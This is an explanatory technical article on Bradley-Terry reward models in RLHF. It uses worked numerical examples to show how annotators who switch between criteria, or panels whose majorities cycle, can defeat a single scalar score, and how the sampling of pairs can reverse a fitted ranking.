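# Reward models with several preference criteria instead of one scalar score

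## How pairwise choices become a single reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers of AI chatbots train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then use the reward model to train another model or to select among that model's answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually gives each answer a single score. The statistical theory behind this score, the Bradley-Terry model, treats each choice as a noisy measurement of the difference between the two answers' scores.

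People care about several things in an answer, such as its correctness, safety and length. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model compresses into a single number. Whether one number can represent people's preferences depends more on how they combine their criteria than on how many they have.

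### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of the same course. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Annotators may be paid contractors, users of a chat product who see two replies side by side, or other language models instructed how to judge.

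Many interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer over the other. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that developers usually reduce the rating to a binary label, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". He notes that a chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, so both may be wrong. The label also omits the reason for the choice, so an annotator who liked the first sky answer for its accuracy and another who liked it for its tone leave the same record.

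To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out. Write s(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

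The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. The same statement is simpler in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the opposite choice:

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = s(A) − s(B)

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo applied the formula to chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

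Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each labelled pair it reduces the loss

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(s(rejected) − s(chosen)))

averaged over the dataset. Suppose the current scores of three answers are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and −0.5 for C. The gap between A and B is 1.0, so the predicted probability of choosing A over B is 0.73. For B over C the gap is 1.5 and the probability 0.82; for A over C, 2.5 and 0.92. If an annotator picks A over B, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator picks B, it is 1.31, and the adjustment to the scores is nearly three times as large. With a thousand annotators on this one pair, 731 of whom chose A, the average loss would be smallest at a gap of almost exactly 1.0.

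In a reward-modelling dataset, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that used the Bradley-Terry model to rank 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per language model. With so few comparisons per answer, the reward model has to generalize from some answers to others with similar features, and the true choice probability for any given pair remains unobserved.

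Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In rejection sampling, they generate several answers to a prompt and train the language model on the highest-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model to increase its expected score minus a penalty for diverging from the original model.

### What the number means

A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, because adding 10 to all three scores in the example leaves every probability unchanged. Statisticians remove this ambiguity by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Reward models are more ambiguous because both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the labels equally well. A poem that scores 2.0 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily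 better than a computer program that scores 1.0 on another.

The noise in people's choices sets the unit of the reward score. A gap of 1.0 between two answers always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. Economists often treat the noise as a separate parameter and divide the underlying values by it, as Si (2026) does in *Is Complexity the Problem?*. Values of 4 and 2 with a noise parameter of 2 lead to exactly the same choices as values of 2 and 1 with a noise parameter of 1, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. A fitted score already includes this division by the noise. If a second group of annotators held the same opinions but chose half as noisily, every gap would double.

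Apparent noise in the choices may also be disagreement between people. Si points out that if 60% of choices favour A over B, each person may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A and the rest always B. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models by assuming that every annotator decides deterministically, as in the second case, and that the randomness comes from biases that differ between annotators. The fitted gap between the two scores is 0.41 in both cases, so a small gap can mean that two answers are about equally good or that people disagree sharply about them.

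A reward scale assigns each answer a number. The order of the numbers has a fixed meaning across comparisons, and on stronger scales so do the differences between them. How strong a scale developers need depends on how they use it. Picking the best of several answers uses only the order, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same winner. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, which would make Bradley-Terry one option among several. Their argument is convincing for selection but less so for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where the sizes of the gaps matter because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

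### Three assumptions in one formula

Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with a choice probability. A Bradley-Terry model must reproduce these 45 probabilities with nine free parameters. It does so by relying on three assumptions, each of which can fail separately. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) arranges them from general to specific.

The most general assumption is that each answer has one score, and that the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on their two scores, rising with the first answer's score and falling with the second's. Economists call this simple scalability.

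A stricter assumption is that only the difference between the scores matters. An example of what this adds needs four answers. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, so the gap from A to B is wider than the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to both makes the gap from A to C wider than the gap from B to D, so A must beat C more often than B beats D. If people choose A over C 75% of the time and B over D 80% of the time, no model based only on differences fits. A model with one score per answer may still fit, for example if B beats C 65% of the time and A beats D 90% of the time.

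The strictest assumption is the logistic curve, which makes odds multiply. If people choose A over B with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5) and B over C with probability 0.8 (odds of 4), the model predicts that they choose A over C with odds of 6, or probability 0.857. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal curve and predicts 0.863. Hamilton and colleagues report that fits of the two models are usually very similar. The choice of curve is therefore the least worrying of the three assumptions. Changing it also does little to capture judgments based on several criteria, because both models assume that each answer has a single score.

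One justification for the logistic curve is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It requires that the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same in a set of any size, whatever else is on offer. If people choose among A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then without C they must choose A with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. In general, an option's probability in a smaller set equals its probability in the full set divided by the total full-set probability of the options that remain. Hamilton and colleagues show that this holds if and only if each option has a fixed positive strength and people choose in proportion to strength. For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with the score as the logarithm of the strength.

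Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. A traveller is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even. Since the traveller does not care about colour, all three options become equally likely, and the probability of driving falls from one half to one third. A real traveller would probably still drive half the time. The axiom ignores how similar the options are, and two candidate answers from the same language model can be as similar as the two buses.

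### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Scores can't be observed directly, so any test of the one-score assumption has to use choice probabilities. Such a test checks probabilistic versions of transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These versions apply to any three answers for which P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half.

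- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the two, and strictly larger if both are above one half.

He and Natenzon illustrate the conditions with P(A over B) = 0.6 and P(B over C) = 0.8. The outcome then turns on the third probability:

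| P(A over C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.55 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.70 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.82 | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.857 | holds | holds | holds | holds |

Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to having one score per answer, provided that no choice is completely certain. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved that moderate stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the choice probability depends on the score difference divided by a distance between the two options, so that similar options are easier to compare. Weak stochastic transitivity guarantees little more than a consistent order.

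Tversky and Russo showed that the strong condition can fail even in a simple task. They asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas and which the inmates chose equally often when comparing them with each other. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the one of similar shape but only 67% of the time against the one of different shape. Strong transitivity would have required at least 85% in both cases. No single-score model fits these choices, even though area was the only criterion.

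### Several criteria, one score

The converse matters more for reward models: people can use many criteria and still choose as if by one score. A criterion is one respect in which people compare answers, such as correctness, safety or brevity. Scalarisation combines several criterion scores into one number, usually by a weighted sum. Let correctness have weight 1 and brevity weight 0.5, and give three answers these ratings:

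| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each sum is the answer's score from the earlier example plus 1. An annotator who weighs the two criteria this way in every comparison, with logistic noise, will choose A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.82 and A over C with probability 0.92. A Bradley-Terry model fits these probabilities exactly, even though A rates higher on correctness and B on brevity. The same is true of any fixed rule that computes one number from an answer's own ratings, as long as the probability of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference between their numbers.

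In criterion switching, an annotator decides different comparisons by different criteria, for example by judging one pair of responses on correctness and the next on brevity. A fixed set of weights on the criteria cannot describe these choices.

Si discusses a case with the same structure, in which the criteria vary between people. In an experiment on snack foods, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would put the last figure above 84%. Yet the following mixture of people, each with a fixed ranking and no noise at all, reproduces all three numbers:

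| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |

One person who randomly picked a ranking from this list before each choice would produce the same data. These snack choices still satisfy moderate transitivity, so the three snacks can be ranked even though no single score fits the choices. Some other mixtures of rankings produce a preference cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so the options can't be ranked.

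## How switching between criteria can defeat any single score

The usual explanation for preference cycles is that different criteria decide different comparisons. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, gives this explanation for choices in general, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, gives it for human feedback. The explanation is incomplete, because some kinds of switching leave a single score intact. The outcome depends on what determines the weight of each criterion:

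| What determines the weights | Example | Is one score per answer enough for each prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they are fixed) | Correctness always counts twice as much as brevity | Yes |
| The prompt | Correctness counts most for a medical question, style for a poem | Yes |
| The pair of answers | Correctness decides unless the answers are about equally correct; then brevity does | Not always |
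| Chance, or the annotator | Correctness decides 60% of comparisons and brevity 40% | Not always |

The two "yes" entries assume logistic noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

### Criteria that depend on the prompt

The earlier example with correctness and brevity showed that one score fits an annotator with fixed weights. Weights that change with the prompt are just as harmless. Suppose an annotator gives correctness a weight of 0.9 for medical questions and 0.2 for poems, and gives the remaining weight to style. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is then

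s(x, y) = w(x) × correctness(x, y) + (1 − w(x)) × style(x, y)

A reward model can learn this score because it receives the prompt along with the answer. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so w(x) is constant within every comparison. Some developers ask for this kind of switching. For example, *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes separate annotation criteria for different types of prompt.

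According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), a Bradley-Terry model fits if and only if each answer to a prompt has a strength that stays the same whichever answer it is compared with, as in Luce's choice axiom. The strengths can change in any way from prompt to prompt.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the condition holds if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as one generator of good answers and another of bad ones. A Bradley-Terry model can fit such synthetic comparisons perfectly, but this fit is not evidence about how people combine criteria.

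The prompt also has to contain whatever determines the weights. A beginner and an expert may ask for an explanation of recursion in the same words. An annotator who pictures the beginner one time and the expert the next will switch criteria even though the prompt is the same. The reward model can't distinguish this from random switching based on its inputs.

### Tversky's threshold rule

The standard example of a rule in which the pair determines the criterion comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. An employer cares much more about applicants' intelligence than about their experience, but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants differ in intelligence by more than a threshold ε, the employer picks the more intelligent one. Otherwise the employer picks the more experienced one. Three applicants have these scores:

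| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Suppose an employer prefers the more intelligent of two applicants when their intelligence differs by more than ε, and the more experienced one otherwise. Applicants x and y differ in intelligence by exactly ε, as do y and z, so the employer goes by experience and prefers x to y and y to z. But z is more intelligent than x by 2ε, so the employer prefers z to x. These choices involve no noise, so the employer would repeat this cycle every time.

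Such a rule is a lexicographic semiorder. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) defines it for any number of criteria. The chooser ranks the criteria by importance, finds the first one on which the two options differ by more than the threshold, and picks the option that is better on it. Later criteria don't affect the choice, however much the options differ on them.

The threshold makes cycles possible. If ε were zero, the rule would rank applicants the way a dictionary orders words, without cycles. When ε is positive, small differences that the chooser ignores one at a time can add up to a large one. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras because each adds little to the price. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the buyer would now rather have the basic model than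 pay $504 for the extras together. Tversky also found that some undergraduates chose between gambles, and between college applicants, roughly as his rule predicts.

Instructions to annotators contain similar rules. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, annotators prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and may decide by length if the answers tie on all three. Whether this rule can produce a cycle depends on what counts as a tie. If annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 and a tie means equal ratings, the rule is a dictionary order and can't cycle. If a tie means that two answers seem about equally good side by side, it is a threshold rule, which can cycle.

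OpenAI used a more elaborate rule in its final evaluations of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They made an exception if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medicine or law. The condition about domains depends on the prompt and is harmless. The rest depends on the pair and can cause a cycle. Suppose "much more helpful" means by at least 3 points and "slightly less truthful" means by at most 1 point:

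| Answer | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 9.5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

B is only 2 points more helpful than A, so the more truthful A wins. B beats C for the same reason. But C is 4 points more helpful than A and only 1 point less truthful, so C beats A.

### Why linearity matters

Cycles can occur even if an annotator considers every criterion in every comparison. Tversky showed this with his additive difference model, in which the annotator compares two answers one criterion at a time and then adds up the advantages and disadvantages. The annotator prefers A to B if

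φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)) > 0

where u₁(A) is A's rating on criterion 1, and the difference function φ₁ converts a difference in ratings into an advantage. Each difference function is continuous and increasing, and swapping the answers reverses its sign. The threshold rule is a limiting case, in which the difference function for the most important criterion is zero up to ε.

Tversky proved that whether the model is transitive depends on the number of criteria:

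- With one criterion, it is always transitive.
- With two, it is transitive if and only if both difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, meaning that doubling a difference always doubles the advantage.

If all the functions are linear, the model reduces to a weighted sum of ratings, which is scalarisation with fixed weights. With three or more criteria, this is the only version of the model that never produces a cycle. The theorem covers every possible combination of ratings, so a nonlinear model may still rank a particular set of answers consistently.

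Linearity matters because differences in ratings add up along a chain of comparisons. The difference between A and C on any criterion equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If the difference functions are linear, the advantages add up in the same way, so if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A must be ahead of C. With curved functions, the advantage over two steps can differ from the sum of the advantages at each step, and the total can change sign. Take three answers with the following ratings:

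| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A plain sum gives every answer 3 points. Now suppose the annotator gives large differences extra weight by cubing each difference before adding. A differs from B by +2, −1 and −1, and the cubes sum to 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, so A wins. B differs from C by −1, +2 and −1, so B wins by the same margin. A differs from C by +1, +1 and −2, and the cubes sum to 1 + 1 − 8 = −6, so C wins. The annotator's preferences form a cycle even though the annotator applies the same rule to all three criteria in every comparison.

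### A cycle from random switching

The same curvature causes cycles when chance determines the criterion. Suppose criterion 1 decides 60% of comparisons and criterion 2 decides the other 40%. The answers have these scores:

| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | 60/40 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model for whichever criterion applies. This is a mixture model, in which each comparison comes from one of several hidden scoring functions picked at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the same two steps in a more general model, where a set of scores is drawn first and the choice then depends on the difference between two of them.

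On criterion 1, A scores 1 point less than B, so the annotator chooses A with probability 0.269. On criterion 2, A scores 4 points more, and the probability is 0.982. The overall probability of choosing A over B is therefore

0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.554

The gaps between B and C are the same, so B beats C with the same probability. C scores 2 points more than A on criterion 1 and 8 points less on criterion 2, so the probability of choosing C over A is

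0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.529

The last column of this table shows an annotator who instead blends the two criteria 60/40 in every comparison:

| Choice | Criterion 1 only | Criterion 2 only | Switching 60/40 | Blending 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 26.9% | 98.2% | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| B over C | 26.9% | 98.2% | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| C over A | 88.1% | 0.03% | 52.9% | 11.9% |

The switching annotator usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any single score will fail to reproduce at least one of these three majorities. For the blending annotator, the scores 3.2, 2.2 and 1.2 reproduce all the probabilities exactly. Both annotators use the same ratings and the same 60/40 split. The only difference is that the blending annotator averages the ratings before choosing, while the switching annotator picks one criterion each time, which averages the choice probabilities.

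These averages differ because the logistic curve flattens out. On both criteria, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between neighbouring answers. On criterion 1, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing the better answer from 73.1% to 88.1%. On criterion 2, doubling it from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.97%. So criterion 1 has more influence when the annotator compares A with C than when they compare either with B, while the influence of criterion 2 barely changes. Blending avoids this, because a gap of 8 adds twice as much to the total as a gap of 4.

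The cycle also depends on the noise. The two criteria rank the answers in opposite orders, so if the higher-ranked answer always won under each criterion, C would beat B, B would beat A and C would beat A, each 60% of the time.

Tversky's theorem shows how general the problem is. An annotator prefers A to B more often than not if the probability minus one half is positive. In a mixture, this quantity is a sum with one term per criterion: the criterion's share of comparisons, multiplied by the amount by which its own choice probability exceeds one half. Each term increases with the score gap and changes sign when the answers swap places, so the mixture is an additive difference model with curved difference functions. It follows that:

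- With two criteria that each decide half the comparisons, the difference functions are identical and there are no cycles.
- With two criteria that have unequal shares, some possible sets of answers produce a cycle.
- With three or more criteria, some possible sets of answers produce a cycle whatever the shares.

With the scores in the example, a cycle appears only if criterion 1 decides between about 57% and 68% of comparisons. Outside this range, the annotator's choices give a consistent order, but a single score may still not fit them. When each criterion decides half of the comparisons, the annotator chooses A over B and B over C 62.5% of the time each, but A over C only 55.9% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the moderate and strong versions, which rules out any single-score model.

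Letting the shares vary with the prompt does not rule out a cycle. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) model human preferences as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models whose shares depend on the prompt. If the shares are 60/40 on even one prompt and the answers have the scores above, the cycle remains on that prompt. They also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error, but that error is in its training loss, which can be high without any cycle.

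### When a group cycles and its members do not

A mixture can also describe a group of annotators who disagree. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on training language models without a single reward score, includes an example with three annotators. Each scores the answers and always picks the one with the higher score:

| Annotator | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |
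| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who formalised the paradox in the 18th century. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the 13th century.

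The group's preferences can cycle because a different set of people makes up each majority. Only annotator 1 belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C, so only annotator 1 has to prefer A to C. The other two prefer C to A. In general, if a fraction p of a group prefers A to B and a fraction q prefers B to C, at least p + q − 1 of the group must hold both views and therefore prefer A to C. Two majorities of 75% guarantee that at least half the group prefers A to C, while two majorities of 67% guarantee only about a third.

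Voting also discards the size of each difference. If the three annotators averaged their scores instead of voting, every answer would get 5, and the cycle would become a three-way tie. But this average is meaningful only if a point means the same from every annotator, which comparisons alone can't establish.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model can represent a group's preferences in the weakest sense, by giving the higher score to whichever answer the majority prefers. They prove that, without exact ties, this is possible if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so checking triples is enough. In their simulation of three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produced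 a cycle.

Liu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed number of annotators (at least three), a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. In the more general version, each annotator builds a ranking at random, picking the top answer with probability proportional to its strength, then repeating the process with the answers that remain. This is Luce's choice rule, so a single score would fit a large population of such annotators exactly. The result is less damaging to reward models than it first appears, because the cycles come from asking a small panel about many answers.

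A cycle in pooled choices therefore doesn't show that any individual has cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of preferences*, a reanalysis of Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, makes the same point about one person's repeated choices, which can come from a mixture of rankings like the one for the snacks. Large enough majorities can rule out such a mixture. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so under a mixture of rankings the probabilities of choosing in line with those preferences sum to at most 2. The sum is exactly 2 for the three annotators above and 1.64 in the 60/40 example. It is 3 for an employer who follows Tversky's threshold rule without error, so no mixture of consistent rankings can explain those choices.

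## What a Bradley-Terry fit returns when its assumption fails

A preference cycle rules out a single score, but a single score can also fail when people's choices give a consistent order. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that one score per answer can reproduce all the choice probabilities if and only if the cycle sum is zero on every closed loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. A loop's cycle sum is the total of the log odds of preferring each answer to the next.

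If the scores exist, each log odds is a difference between two scores. Around a loop, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct the scores by giving A a score of 0 and every other answer the total log odds along a chain of comparisons from it to A. Any two chains from the same answer to A form a loop, so they have the same total and we can use either. This proof assumes that chains of comparisons connect all the answers and that no choice is completely certain, since certainty would make the log odds infinite.

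Here are the log odds for some of the earlier examples, with the sums calculated before rounding:

| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −2.50 | 0 |
| Annotator who switches criteria 60/40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Annotator who switches criteria 50/50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.79 |
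| Three annotators whose majorities cycle | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

The cycle sum is larger for the 50/50 annotator, who has no preference cycle, than for the 60/40 annotator, who has one. This can happen because a cycle sum measures how far the log odds are from being additive, not whether the majority preferences form a cycle.

If people compare every pair, checking loops of three answers is enough. For ten answers, this gives 36 independent conditions. A typical reward-modelling dataset has no loops, because each answer appears in only one comparison. Scores can then match any choice probabilities, so the test cannot be applied until someone collects more comparisons among the same answers.

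The fixed strengths that Pukdee and colleagues require amount to the same test. For a given prompt, let N(A, B) be the share of records in which A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The strengths h must then satisfy, for every pair in the data,

N(A, B) / N(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

Around any loop the strengths cancel, so the odds multiply to 1 and their logarithms sum to 0.

In the synthetic datasets with separate generators for chosen and rejected answers, an answer's strength is its frequency among the chosen answers divided by its frequency among the rejected ones. An answer that makes up 30% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones has a strength of 3 and therefore a score of log 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that whenever a Bradley-Terry model fits, some dataset of this kind has the same choice probabilities. The real dataset may still have been generated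 differently, because it can pair the answers in other proportions.

### The closest single score

Developers can train a reward model without running any such test, and training still converges. If chains of comparisons connect all the answers, the loss has at most one minimum, apart from the arbitrary constant that one can add to every score. Pukdee and colleagues show what lies at this minimum. The average loss equals a constant plus

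the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of KL(true choice probability, predicted choice probability)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the extra loss from predicting a choice with the model's probability instead of the true one. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

If a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, all the divergences can be zero at once and these proportions don't matter. Otherwise, a better prediction for one pair means a worse prediction for another, and the proportions determine which pairs the model predicts less accurately.

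Xing works out the result for choices that are fairly close to even. The logistic curve is nearly straight there, so the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares problem: find the scores whose differences come closest to the log odds. This splits each log odds into two parts,

log odds = difference in fitted scores + cyclic part

The split comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which used it to separate a global ranking from local inconsistencies in rating data. With three answers it is easy to do by hand. The fitted differences sum to zero around the loop, so the cyclic parts have to carry the entire cycle sum. Least squares divides it among the three pairs in inverse proportion to how often each appears. With equal sampling, each pair gets a third. For the 60/40 annotator, a third of 0.55 is 0.183:

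| Choice | Log odds | Difference in fitted scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.218 | 0.034 | 0.183 |
| B over C | 0.218 | 0.034 | 0.183 |
| C over A | 0.115 | −0.069 | 0.183 |

The fitted ranking is A, B, C, with gaps of about 0.034 between adjacent scores. For the annotator who blends the same two criteria 60/40, the gaps are 1.0. The fitted model predicts that the switching annotator chooses A over B 50.9% of the time, but the true rate is 55.4%. It predicts a rate of 51.7% for A over C, but the true rate is 47.1%.

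Xing also gives a formula for the information that any single score must lose:

extra loss per comparison ≈ 1/8 × average of (cyclic part)²

The average again weights each pair by its share of the comparisons. In this example the extra loss is 0.183² / 8, or 0.0042. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.693, and perfect knowledge of the probabilities would lower it by only 0.0045, because the annotator's choices are close to even. The single score therefore achieves only about 7% of the possible reduction. A developer who watched only the training loss would have little reason to notice, because 0.0042 is so small next to 0.693.

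The formula is an approximation for near-even choices, but it stays reasonably accurate outside that range. For the cycle of two-thirds majorities, it gives a loss of 0.060, compared with the exact value of 0.057. In Xing's test on votes from Chatbot Arena, it was accurate to within about 12%.

The inconsistency a reward model encounters also depends on which answers it can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the avoidable loss into two terms. The first comes from treating different answers as identical, and the second from inconsistent preferences among the answers the model distinguishes. A richer internal representation reduces the first term and can increase the second. In the paper's example, two-thirds majorities form a cycle among answers with two features. A model that uses only the first feature has to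 give A and C the same score. A model that uses both can separate them, but then has to fit preferences with a cycle sum of 2.08.

A richer representation can't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can always ignore the extra detail. Dong and colleagues conclude that it can make the overall fit worse, but in their example the best fit gives all three answers equal scores whether the model uses one feature or two. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The rise beyond that point must come from how the models were fitted, for instance from limited data.

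### The choice of pairs can reverse the ranking

Suppose that the 60/40 annotator now compares A with C four times as often as each of the other pairs. The choice probabilities stay the same, and so does the cycle sum of 0.55. But the pair A–C now gets only a quarter as much of it as each other pair, so the cyclic parts are 0.244, 0.244 and 0.061. Subtracting them from the log odds reverses the ranking:

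| | Equal sampling | A–C four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted score of A minus that of B | 0.034 | −0.027 |
| Fitted score of B minus that of C | 0.034 | −0.027 |
| Fitted ranking | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Majorities that the ranking contradicts | C over A | A over B, B over C |
| Extra loss per comparison | 0.0042 | 0.0028 |

The ranking flips once A and C are compared about 1.9 times as often as the other pairs. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the reversed scores more precise. The extra loss is lower under the skewed sampling, even though the ranking contradicts the majority on two pairs instead of one, because the model fits the most frequent pair best.

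The same thing can happen on language model leaderboards. Sargent, Sun and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) that evaluation platforms rarely choose pairs evenly. They may favor closely ranked models to settle the order, new models to place them quickly, or strong models to keep users satisfied. If the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, two platforms with different policies for choosing pairs can produce different rankings from identical human preferences, however many votes they collect.

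Their remedy is to divide each comparison's contribution by the probability that the platform would pick that pair. In the example above, each comparison of A with C would count a quarter as much, and the fit would return to A, B, C. This makes the result independent of the sampling policy but not correct, since the equally weighted ranking also contradicts a majority. The method also requires every pair to have some chance of being picked. That is practical on a leaderboard of a few dozen models, but a reward model has to score an unlimited number of possible answers, most of which annotators will never compare.

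### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

In the 60/40 example every ranking contradicts at least one majority, which might explain why the fit returns a bad one. Xing constructs a case in which all three majorities are right and together give the correct order. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, so people choose the better answer 60%, 60% and 88% of the time. (Xing uses ε, ε and 5ε for any small ε, and reports the same outcome at ε = 0.4.)

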